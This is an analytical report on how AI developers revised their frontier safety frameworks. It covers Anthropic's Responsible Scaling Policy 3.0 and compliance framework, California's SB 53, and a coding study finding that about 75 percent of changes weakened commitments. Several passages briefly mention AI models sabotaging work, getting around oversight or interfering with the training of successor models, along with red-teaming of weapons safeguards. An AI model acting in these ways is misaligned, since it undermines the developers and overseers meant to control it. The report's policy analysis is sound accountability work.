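Zhu first coded the trigger as removed. Two of three repeat runs matched it to the schedule for Risk Reports, and Zhu changed the outcome to weakened. The two passages share little wording, and the trigger covers when to test a model while the schedule covers when to publish a report. They still have a similar effect, because a Risk Report must include evidence from evaluations, so Anthropic must have some by the time the report is due.

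The effect is easiest to see with an invented case. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that its tests place at five times the effective compute of the last one it fully assessed, only two months after that assessment. Under version 2.2, the fourfold trigger would require a new comprehensive assessment, ideally finished within about a month. Under version 3.0, the duty depends on how the company uses the model:

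- If it releases the model to the public and judges it significantly more capable than those in the last Risk Report, it has to publish a discussion of how the risks have changed.
- If it uses the model only internally and judges that it poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it has thirty days to publish such a discussion.
- If it does neither, it doesn't have to do anything before the next Risk Report, which need not cover the model.

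In each case, Anthropic now uses its judgement instead of a number. The fixed schedule is at least as frequent as before, and the results are public. Zhu reasonably codes the change as "weakened", because losing the fourfold trigger matters most when progress is fast, but a reader interested mainly in disclosure could fairly call it mixed. The announcement mentions the new schedule but not the loss of the old trigger.

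#### Security audits

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to develop plans for auditing its security programme and sharing the findings with management. The plans were expected to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sampling of its controls, and tests by industry-renowned experts. Zhu first coded this requirement as removed, but changed the code to relocated after all three repeat runs matched it to a passage in a companion document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

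The code doesn't show that detail was lost. The companion passage mentions independent review, penetration testing (simulated break-ins) and tabletop exercises, but not sampling, the standing of the testers, or reports to management. If Anthropic had put the same passage in the policy itself, a coder would probably have recorded a weakening. Zhu's scheme allows only one outcome per commitment, so an analyst needs another column to record what changed when the commitment moved.

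### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic first published the compliance framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before California's transparency law took effect. The framework covers that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic says it will put legal requirements that go beyond the policy into separate documents.

The compliance framework describes Anthropic's security controls and sorts risks into tiers within four categories, one of which is harmful manipulation and another sabotage and loss of control. In it, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update. Zhu reproduces the changelog, which is shown here with the policy versions it followed.

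| Version | Date | Main changes | Preceding policy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 19, 2025 | First version | 2.2 |
| 1.1 | March 2, 2026 | Revised the tiers in all four categories; added early tiers for harmful manipulation | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | June 8, 2026 | Revised the thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons | 3.3 |
| 2 | July 24, 2026 | Revised the automated-research threshold again, to match the policy | 3.4 |

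Anthropic revised the automated-research threshold in the policy on April 2 and in the compliance framework on June 8, so the two documents seem to have defined it differently for about two months.

The audit row can't be fully checked because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of the compliance framework from the site that hosted them. The passage Zhu found is in the July 2026 version, published five months after the policy lost its audit provision, and readers can't check whether the framework already contained it in February. If it did, the two commitments overlapped until Anthropic deleted one. If it didn't, neither document contained a commitment to independent security reviews for some months.

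### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0. First, the policy's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because quick tests could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low but didn't show that it was high either. Second, governments had acted slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness. Third, a company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels on its own. For example, Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that the strongest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible".

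Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose. It also argued that a developer that paused alone might leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development.

Holden Karnofsky, who had written about "if-then" commitments for AI developers in 2024, advocated for the changes from inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky thinks the strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and aspirational goals are better. Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the original commitments.

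Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before breaking the old rules. He still thinks it broke promises that others had relied on, and that this makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. In Anthropic's defence, the old policy had a procedure for changes and a footnote about lowering safeguards, so anyone who read all of it would have known its terms could change. But this doesn't fully answer his objection, because a promise that its author can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives other companies little reason to hold back.

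The reasons also cover only some of the changes. The argument about competitors explains the new conditions on pausing, and the RAND finding helps explain why the higher security level became a recommendation. Neither explains why Anthropic dropped the list of capabilities under watch, the commitment to notify the US government, or the coverage of nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic may have had good reasons for these changes, but a correspondence table would have to leave the reasons blank.

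### Revisions since version 3.0 and the Roadmap archive

Version 3.4, from July 2026, appears to still be current as of early December. By that version, Anthropic had also renamed the sabotage threshold "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" without changing its definition.

Anthropic has also begun to record policy changes in its Risk Reports. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, with headings on the thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons, the dates each report covers, redactions, and governance. Because Anthropic revised these thresholds in different versions of the policy, the section combines several updates, which helps readers who follow the reports but not the individual redlines.

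For Roadmap goals, Anthropic keeps a more precise record. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is an archive of former goals, to which the company moves a goal once it has completed or "meaningfully modified" it. The entry for red-teaming shows what the archive preserves:

- **Original text:** Anthropic set the goal on February 19, 2026, with a target date of January 1, 2027. It would develop an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards, and the method had to match or exceed the combined results of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries.
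- **Status:** It completed the goal on October 6, 2026, and removed it from the Roadmap on October 19.
- **Evidence:** It built an automated system and compared it with bug bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11.

This resembles how NIST marks withdrawn controls, but has the advantage of keeping the old wording on the page. It lets readers tell a goal Anthropic met from one it gave up, which they could not do by comparing two Roadmaps. Its weak point is the word "meaningfully", because Anthropic decides which edits qualify, though it also promises to list every change on the Roadmap itself.

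Moving a completed Roadmap goal to the archive doesn't change the policy's text. In version 3.4, the company column still lists better internal red-teaming among the things Anthropic "will" do, with the slightly stronger requirement that it "performs better" than the bug bounty participants. According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The Roadmap goal behind this entry has been in the archive since October, so an analyst who reads only the policy would count a completed goal as a current commitment.

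## When does a moved provision count as deleted?

Zhu coded Anthropic's commitment to security audits as relocated, because the closest surviving passage is in the company's Frontier Compliance Framework. Another analyst could reasonably call the commitment deleted, because the policy no longer contains it. An analyst focused on function could call it preserved, because Anthropic still states that its security controls undergo independent review. The classification depends on what the analyst is trying to find out.

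### Three positions

On the *document view*, a provision that leaves the framework is deleted, even if the developer publishes it elsewhere. The best argument for this view is that a framework's procedures for making the company keep its promises cover only the framework's own contents. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, describes such procedures in Anthropic's policy, including an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations and a yearly outside review of compliance. A promise that moves to another document loses these protections unless the new document has similar ones.

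A promise also works partly through publicity. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's old pause commitment made deploying a model without adequate protections more damaging to the company's reputation, because this would have attracted public scrutiny. A promise in a document that few people read has less of this effect. The document view is also the easiest to apply consistently, since two analysts with the same two files will search the same text.

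On the *functional view*, an obligation that is still in force anywhere is preserved. Someone worried about dangerous models mainly wants to know what the developer has to do, and a duty to hold a yearly audit is the same duty in a security document as in a framework. The document view makes the result depend on where an obligation is written. If two developers make the same forty promises, one in a single document and the other in three, an analyst who reads only the main frameworks will conclude that the second developer promises less.

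Developers can have good reasons for moving text. Security staff may need to update a list of controls more often than the board wants to approve a new policy, and some laws call for separate documents. The drafters of the United States Code take the functional view when they list a moved section's new title instead of recording a repeal.

The main difficulty with the functional view is that an analyst has to know where to look. Zhu's corpus lists nine versions of companion documents, eight from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and Zhu set OpenAI's aside because it appeared too late. If Google DeepMind or Meta had moved a promise to a separate document, Zhu could not have distinguished it from a deleted one.

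On the *separate-outcome view*, relocation gets its own code, distinct from deletion and preservation. Where a promise appears and how firmly it binds are different facts, so a "relocated" row can record the new location without settling whether the promise is still as binding. Readers can then check that location a year later to see whether the promise is still there, which they would have no reason to do if the analyst had coded it as "deleted" or "preserved".

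Developers' own accounts rarely fill this gap. For six of the eight relocations Zhu found, the developer's account omitted the change or didn't state its direction. Stelling and colleagues point out that without changelogs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. This is especially true of a move, which could be either.

Zhu's codebook codes relocation as a separate outcome but groups it with weakening when reporting direction. Of 306 material changes to old commitments, it counts 230 as weakened, removed or relocated, and eight of those are relocations. This grouping is sound for a promise that has become a recommendation to the industry, because "recommend" is the lowest level on Zhu's scale of strength. It is harder to defend for a promise moved to a companion document, where the wording might be the same or even firmer. In the invented framework,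 the pause and audit provisions would both count as relocated, and so as weakenings, although the developer still makes the audit promise word for word. The separate code is the best way to record a move, but the analyst should work out the direction case by case.

### Seven questions about a move

Comparing cases shows which facts matter. The invented pause and audit provisions both left the binding text, and the difference between them is whom the sentence binds and how firmly. OpenAI's persuasion category raises another issue, which is whether a dangerous test result still has any consequence. These cases give three questions about the promise itself:

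1. **Is the actor still the developer?** "Developers should pause" binds nobody in particular.
2. **Is the verb as strong?** A "will" that has become "should" or "aim to" is a weaker promise wherever it appears.
3. **Do the trigger and consequence still connect?** A promise to test for a danger is worth less if nothing has to follow from the result.

An obligation counts as deleted if the new version no longer binds the developer at all or drops the consequence, even if most of the wording remains. It counts as weakened if the verb is only slightly weaker or the trigger is narrower.

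The destination also matters. Suppose two developers move the same audit sentence without changing a word, one to a dated document that a regulator can enforce and the other to a web page that the developer can edit at any time. The duties are identical today, but the one on the web page is much easier to drop.

4. **Who can change the new document, and with what notice?**
5. **Are its earlier versions public?**
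6. **Can anyone enforce it?**
7. **Did the destination exist when the provision left?**

The question about changes matters most when a provision moves to a document that the developer expects to revise often, such as Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. On April 2, 2026, five weeks after the Roadmap's first edition, Anthropic announced on its policy page that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects and had replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. Such revisions are reasonable for a list of goals, but a standing commitment moved there might not stay long.

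The last question is whether a provision was moved, or removed and later added again. If OpenAI dropped a promise in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework and restored it in its Frontier Governance Framework, the promise was in neither document for thirteen months. An analyst should record a removal in 2025 and an addition in 2026, with a note connecting them.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

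Enforceability depends mostly on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Its main duties apply to a *large frontier developer*, defined as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

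The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out what such a developer has to do:

- write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and the internal use of its models
- review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate
- publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a material modification.

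The duty to comply makes a developer's promises legally binding. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, not an employee or customer who finds a broken promise.

A developer may delete a promise from its framework and stop keeping it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change. Readers may therefore learn of the change after it has taken effect. The section also does not require developers to keep superseded versions online.

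According to Zhu, the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess their framework at least every twelve months. Its changelog rule goes slightly further than California's because it covers how the framework changed as well as why. But an entry such as "revised the risk tiers to reflect new threat models" could still satisfy the rule without showing which tier moved or in which direction.

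California's framework rules don't mention moves between documents, so the effect of a move depends on which document the provision leaves and which one it enters. The table assumes that only the developer's designated compliance document counts as its framework under the Act.

| Move | Does California require a justification? | Can the Attorney General enforce the promise afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
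| Compliance framework to voluntary policy | Yes, if the change is material | No |
| Voluntary policy to compliance framework | Only for adding it to the compliance framework, if that is material | Yes |
| Voluntary policy to industry recommendations | No | No |
| One voluntary document to another | No | No |

The assumption behind the table can be challenged. The Act defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". This definition doesn't depend on the developer's label, so it could also describe Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the Act refers to each developer's framework in the singular and requires it to cover all ten topics, so a developer can argue that only the document it wrote for that purpose counts.

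Anthropic takes the narrower reading. Shortly before the Act took effect, it announced a framework for complying with the Act and wrote that the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". If the broader reading is right, the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped two months later was legally binding while it lasted. The duty to justify the change would still have made little difference, because Anthropic published a long explanation anyway.

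A voluntary policy can also create some legal risk on the narrower reading. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it could therefore face a penalty for the claim, even if it faced none for ignoring the policy.

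### Weaker wording with more legal force

Moving a promise into a compliance document can weaken its wording and still add legal force. For security audits, the old wording set out what Anthropic "expect[ed]" its audits to include, while the new wording states as current practice that its controls are "regularly tested". The new wording is firmer on Zhu's scale but covers less. The table shows what would happen if Anthropic stopped each of three practices, again assuming that only the compliance framework counts under the Act.

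| If Anthropic stopped | Under version 2.2 of the policy | Under the compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| All independent review of its security | Broken promise, no penalty for breaking it | The Attorney General could seek a penalty |
| Auditing a sample of its controls | Less than it had led readers to expect | No broken promise |
| Sharing audit findings with management | Broken promise, no penalty for breaking it | No broken promise |

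Anthropic gave one broad promise legal force and dropped two specific ones. The new passage protects better against a company abandoning outside review altogether, but the old one gave critics more to point to if the reviews became superficial, so which change matters more depends on which risk worries an analyst more. The new promise is also hard to enforce, because "regularly" doesn't specify how often and the Attorney General would have to show that a review was overdue.

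This trade-off is likely to recur. If a state can fine a company for breaking promises in one document, the company's lawyers have a reason to keep those promises few and general. The company can then put aims it isn't certain of meeting in a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it describes its voluntary policy as reflecting best practices "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". The phrase "otherwise differs" also allows the policy to require less than the law on some points.

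Zhu's six tests of materiality don't cover enforceability. The test of strength is based on the verb, so a sentence that moved unchanged into a legally binding document would show no material change under any of the six. An analyst should record enforceability in a separate column rather than add it to the verb scale, because a provision can become more enforceable while its verb becomes weaker, or the reverse.

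### The dispute over Anthropic's compliance framework

In a list of criticisms of Anthropic that Mowshowitz reproduces, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin called the compliance framework an "alternative weaker" framework with no binding provisions on *internal deployment*, the company's use of its own models. If he is right, this gap is important, because a model can be dangerous before its public release, for instance by interfering with the training of its successors.

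Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, defended both the compliance framework and the changes in version 3.0 of the policy as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of the California law than the one that passed. That is evidence that the company didn't want weak rules, but it doesn't address what its own framework contains. Flexibility is a reason to have few binding provisions on internal deployment, so it explains the gap Calvin describes without disputing it.

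The Act only partly closes such a gap. Two of the ten topics concern internal use. A developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and mitigations before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the resulting risks, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. But a developer can easily comply with a loose description that doesn't commit it to any particular step. Calvin's objection could therefore be correct even if Anthropic's framework satisfies the Act.

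Whatever its framework says, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Office must restrict access to people with a specific need to know, so the public doesn't see these summaries. The firmest public promises about internal use are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to cover some internal models in its Risk Reports. If Calvin is right, the document the state can enforce is not the one that contains these promises.

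"Weaker" describes the range of risks less accurately. Anthropic announced that the compliance framework covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as sabotage and loss of control. An analyst who read only the policy would record the nuclear, radiological and cyber provisions as removed in version 3.0, but Anthropic had already included these risks in the compliance framework two months earlier. It also has a legal reason to keep them there, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes both expert-level help with any of these weapons and cyberattacks conducted without meaningful human oversight.

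It is harder to establish whether the old safeguards for nuclear threats survived along with the coverage. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance framework, so readers have only its changelog to go on. In the entry on the March 2026 revision, Anthropic writes that it changed the risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers can't tell from this whether the tiers became easier or harder to reach.

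This weakens the claim in Anthropic's announcement that the law, by formalising existing practices, ensures that developers can't quietly abandon them. A developer has to publish a modified framework, so it can't lawfully hide a material change for long. But it can comply by publishing the new text with a general reason for the change, without keeping the old text available. By Zhu's stricter measure, developers failed to identify 60 percent of material changes in their accounts of the three revisions from before the Act took effect, and 67 percent in their accounts of the five from after. These figures are weak evidence about the Act, since at least one of the later revisions, Anthropic's version 3.0, was to a document that Anthropic considers voluntary.

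### The questions applied

To answer all seven questions for the invented example, suppose the separate security document existed before the revision, but the developer can edit it without notice, keeps no public archive of it, and hasn't designated it as its framework under any law. The first four rows of the table are invented and the other three are real.

| Provision | Developer still the actor? | Verb as strong? | Trigger and consequence connected? | Who can change it, with what notice? | Earlier versions public? | Enforceable? | Destination existed? |
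|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and cyber testing (two provisions) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but half as often | As before | As before | As before | Same document |
| Pause | No | No | Yes | As before | As before | Nothing to enforce | Yes, in the new annex |
| Audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developer, no notice | No | No | Yes |
| Approval | Yes, but perhaps another body | Yes | Yes | As before | As before | As before | Same document |
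| OpenAI: persuasion | In part; some rules bind users | Not comparable | No | OpenAI | Yes, for the Model Spec | Unlikely in California | Yes |
| Anthropic: unilateral pause | Yes | Yes | Only in some competitive situations | Anthropic, same day | Yes | Probably not | Yes, in the new version |
| Anthropic: security audits | Yes | Yes, firmer | No report to management | Anthropic, up to 30 days afterwards | No | Yes, by California | Document yes, passage unknown |

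If the framework includes its annexes, the document and functional views give opposite answers for both the invented pause and audit provisions. Under the document view, the pause is kept, because the sentence is still there, and the audit is deleted. Under the functional view, the pause is deleted, because the developer no longer has to pause, and the audit is kept, because the developer still has to hold one. The functional answers are right about what the developer owes today. But the audit promise is now in a document that the developer can change without anyone noticing, so the analyst should record it as relocated and save a copy of that document.

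The persuasion commitment counts as deleted, because a dangerous result no longer leads to a decision about release. California's law is unlikely to restore that link, since persuasion isn't among the harms in its definition of catastrophic risk.

The unilateral pause is harder to classify. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic dropped the commitment, while Zhu found a weakened counterpart in the new promise to delay development when Anthropic is in the lead. The disagreement is partly about how firm the old promise was. Williams and Freund trace its exception for competitors back to version 1.0, where it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 widened the exception in the footnote on competitors that lack equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments in the old policy were conditional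 in principle.

Version 3.0 reversed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from a lower level and adopts stronger safeguards if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic still says it will maintain some measures regardless of competitors, including its existing ASL-3 protections, which Mowshowitz overlooks when he argues that nothing in version 3.0 is a commitment.

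"Weakened" is therefore a fair code for the promise to delay, because Anthropic is still the actor, the verb is still "will", and some situations still trigger a delay. The promise of stronger security at the higher thresholds is now only an industry recommendation. Zhu's codebook would record it as relocated, but it should be coded as deleted because Anthropic no longer commits to it.

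## How much does the choice of matching rule change the result?

Whether Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitment or only weakened it affects what the company still promises about pausing, but not Zhu's overall finding on the direction of change. Zhu traced 306 material changes to old commitments across twelve revisions by seven developers, and put weakened, removed and relocated commitments in one group. That group accounts for 230 of the changes, or 75 percent. In the other 76, the developer strengthened the commitment.

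The calculation is simple:

share = D ÷ (D + S)

D is the number of commitments weakened, removed or relocated, and S is the number strengthened. The formula leaves out 173 additions and every commitment that a revision didn't materially change. The twelve comparisons start from 536 old commitments, counting a commitment again each time its developer revised the framework. Subtracting D and S leaves 230 that didn't materially change, the same number as D. Developers therefore weakened, removed or relocated about 43 percent of their old commitments, left another 43 percent materially unchanged and strengthened 14 percent. The 75 percent is a share of the changes to old commitments, but a reader could easily mistake it for a share of all old commitments.

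### What a missed match does to the share

A missed match adds a false removal and a false addition, but its effect on the share depends on what the developer actually did to the commitment. The table shows the effect of applying ten errors of each kind to Zhu's totals.

| Error | Removals | Additions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As coded | 173 | 230 of 306, 75% |
| Ten weakened commitments coded as removed | 10 more | 183 | 230 of 306, 75% |
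| Ten unchanged commitments coded as removed | 10 more | 183 | 240 of 316, 76% |
| Ten strengthened commitments coded as removed | 10 more | 183 | 240 of 306, 78% |
| Ten new exceptions coded as additions | As coded | 183 | 220 of 296, 74% |

Mistaking a weakening for a removal doesn't change the result, because both count toward D. Missing a strengthened commitment distorts the result most, because it lowers S by one and raises D by one.

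The last row concerns new text that loosens an old rule. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models when it decides on deployment, which version 2.0 did not. Zhu treats this as a weakening of the old deployment rule. An analyst who matches only similar provisions would record the old rule as unchanged and the exception as an addition, so the share would not include the change.

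None of these errors moves the share by more than about three points, but they change the other counts substantially. Zhu found 31 removals in the eight revisions for which the developer published an account, so ten missed matches there would raise that count by a third.

This stability depends on the analyst missing only a few matches. A program that accepts only near-identical wording would miss many more, especially strengthened commitments, since a developer usually has to change the wording to make a commitment firmer. The share would be 88 percent if the program missed half of the 76 and 100 percent if it missed all of them, in which case every developer would appear only to have loosened its commitments.

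Zhu's corrections give a more realistic idea of the error. Zhu re-examined the disputed rows and changed 43 outcome codes and 19 decisions about whether a change was material, which lowered the share from 77 to 75 percent. Several of the corrections changed a removal to a weakening, which did not affect the share. The share would fall to half only if 77 of the 230 commitments were strengthenings that Zhu had coded the wrong way round.

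### What relocations do to the share

Leaving out the eight relocations gives 222 of 298, still about 75 percent. An analyst who takes the functional view would also get about 75 percent, because a preserved commitment isn't a material change. Counting all eight as strengthened, because a regulator might now enforce them, would give 222 of 306, or 73 percent.

The analyst's choice has more effect on the number of deletions. In the eight revisions with a published account, the count ranges from 31 to 39, depending on how many of the relocations are treated as deletions. It could be lower than 31, because other developers may have moved promises to documents that Zhu didn't search.

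Even a large number of undiscovered moves would not reverse the finding on direction. In those eight revisions, D is 187 and S is 54, so the share is 78 percent. If every removed or relocated commitment survived somewhere with its force intact, 148 weakenings and 54 strengthenings would remain, and the share would be 73 percent.

### Choices that move the share further

Some decisions unrelated to finding counterparts have larger effects. One is Zhu's rule that mixed changes count as weakened. Without the 54 mixed changes, the weakened share is 177 of 252, or 70 percent. (These figures imply that 53 of the 54 were counted as weakened, one fewer than the rule requires.) If mixed changes counted as strengthened instead, the share would be 177 of 306, or 58 percent.

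Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models is mixed in this way. The company now requires strong additional evidence that its mitigations can withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The code "weakened" still seems right here, because the new rule permits a release that the old one ruled out. That judgement might not hold for all 54, and a rule that always resolves doubt in the same direction will bias the total.

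Additions have the largest effect. If all 173 counted as strengthenings, D would be 230 out of 479 changes, or 48 percent, and most changes would be improvements. That is too generous, because even a "may" counts as a commitment, and an addition can require little of the developer. A third of the additions come from one document, Meta's 2026 framework, and the Naver comparison overcounts additions. But leaving additions out would ignore new duties such as the Risk Reports that Anthropic's framework now requires, and so understate what the company promises.

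Additions don't belong in a figure for what developers did with promises they had already made, but they do belong in a judgement of whether the framework as a whole became stronger. For that judgement, the analyst has to read each addition and decide what it is worth. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) makes a broader judgement of this kind. It describes the latest frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as fuller, but finds that they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. One would expect 173 additions and 230 losses to produce longer frameworks with looser promises.

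Weighting every change equally is a separate assumption from the matching rule. In Zhu's total, Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly discussions of its framework counts as much as the loss of Anthropic's unilateral pause. Developers with long frameworks and large revisions also contribute more to the total. The table breaks the total down by developer.

| Developer | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Share | Added |
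|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 103 | 14 | 88% | 48 |
| OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 94% | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 16 | 59% | 19 |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 46% | 57 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 69% | 8 |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 73% | 9 |
| xAI | 43 | 23 | 65% | 22 |

Giving each developer the same weight lowers the share of weakenings to 71 percent, and giving each of the twelve revisions the same weight lowers it to 69 percent. Leaving out one developer at a time gives a share between 67 percent (without Anthropic) and 78 percent. Weakenings remain the majority in all of these calculations, but they were the minority in three of the twelve revisions: Meta's, DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, and xAI's small update of December 2025.

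Weighting commitments by importance could change the result for a single developer. Meta strengthened 13 commitments and weakened 11, including the release rule for high-risk models. Counting that rule as four ordinary commitments, which many people would consider too few, makes the weakenings outweigh the strengthenings by 14 to 13.

Zhu's paper gives two different counts of the changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of DeepMind's framework. One table lists 17 weakened and seven strengthened commitments, or 24 changes, but the table that adds up to 306 has 23. Including the extra change would give 230 of 307, still 75 percent.

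### The same revisions under a checklist

Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks against 65 fixed criteria and also listed specific changes in two of the revisions that Zhu traced. Comparing their findings with Zhu's shows the results of two different methods on the same texts.

| Revision | Zhu's count | Changes Stelling and colleagues list | Criteria with lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 weakened, removed or relocated; 10 strengthened; 7 added | 2, both weakenings | 5 |
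| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 weakened, removed or relocated; 7 strengthened; 8 added | 5, all weakenings | 4 |

Both methods show that the two developers loosened commitments, and they identify mostly the same passages. For xAI, both methods found a weaker promise of outside testing. Stelling and colleagues also found that "may" had replaced "would" in several places. For example, the February text committed xAI to notify law enforcement immediately, but under the August text it "may notify" them. For DeepMind, both methods identified the vaguer thresholds, the shorter account of monitoring after release, the optional updates to safety cases, the new clause on competitors, and the loss of the named councils.

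The two studies agree partly because Zhu used all five DeepMind changes, and the xAI change on outside testing, as worked examples to calibrate the coding. Zhu checked each one against the original documents, which is good evidence that the passages changed as described. But the two studies didn't find these changes independently, so their agreement on them adds little support for the 75 percent figure.

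The most obvious difference is that Zhu found 17 strengthened commitments across the two revisions, while the list by Stelling and colleagues has none. Stelling and colleagues wanted to illustrate how commitments had weakened without clear justification, not to record every change. Someone who treated their list as complete would see that all seven changes were weakenings and conclude that neither company had improved anything.

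The result also depends on the size of the unit being counted. Stelling and colleagues count DeepMind's less precise thresholds as one change, although it covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Tracing each threshold separately would give at least three changes. This explains part of the gap between five changes and 17, and the rest comes from weakenings that Stelling and colleagues had no reason to list.

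They also differ on one match. Stelling and colleagues write that xAI's August framework no longer has a commitment to external testing of safeguards, while Zhu matched the earlier commitment to a weaker promise. The commitment counts as deleted only under the first reading, but it belongs to D under both.

A checklist can give important practices more weight, but it is less sensitive to change in a framework that already scores badly. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 16 percent overall and 5 percent for risk treatment, so many criteria had few points left to lose. Their list of changes names the criteria affected but does not give the size of each drop in score, so Zhu's 17 weakenings cannot be converted into points.

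Neither method gives much prominence to what may be the most serious change in xAI's revision. Stelling and colleagues mention in a footnote, citing Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch scorecard, that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and that the August version removed them. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. In a commitment count, this change takes up at most a few of 27 rows, but an analyst who wanted to know whether the framework still constrained xAI's newest model would probably list it first.

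### Coders and company practice

Zhu's margin of error puts the overall share between 70 and 80 percent. This range covers chance variation in the process that produced the revisions, but not systematic mistakes in the coding. Claude models did the first coding and all the repeat coding, and the one person who settled disputes had also written the codebook and formed the hypothesis. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows and found weakening shares of 78 and 77 percent, compared with 85 percent in Zhu's final codes for the same rows. The sample is small, but a gap of seven or eight points is larger than the effect of any ten missed matches in the first table, so independent human coding would be a better use of time than refining the matching rule further.

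The eight relocations are also too few to show what usually happens to relocated promises. They barely affect the share because there are so few, but their effect could grow if developers move more commitments into the documents they write for regulators.

Both methods measure only what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public documents, or do the reverse. The 75 percent therefore doesn't measure how much less careful developers have become. A promise can also stay in force on paper without having much effect. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Comparing versions would not have revealed this, because the text did not change.
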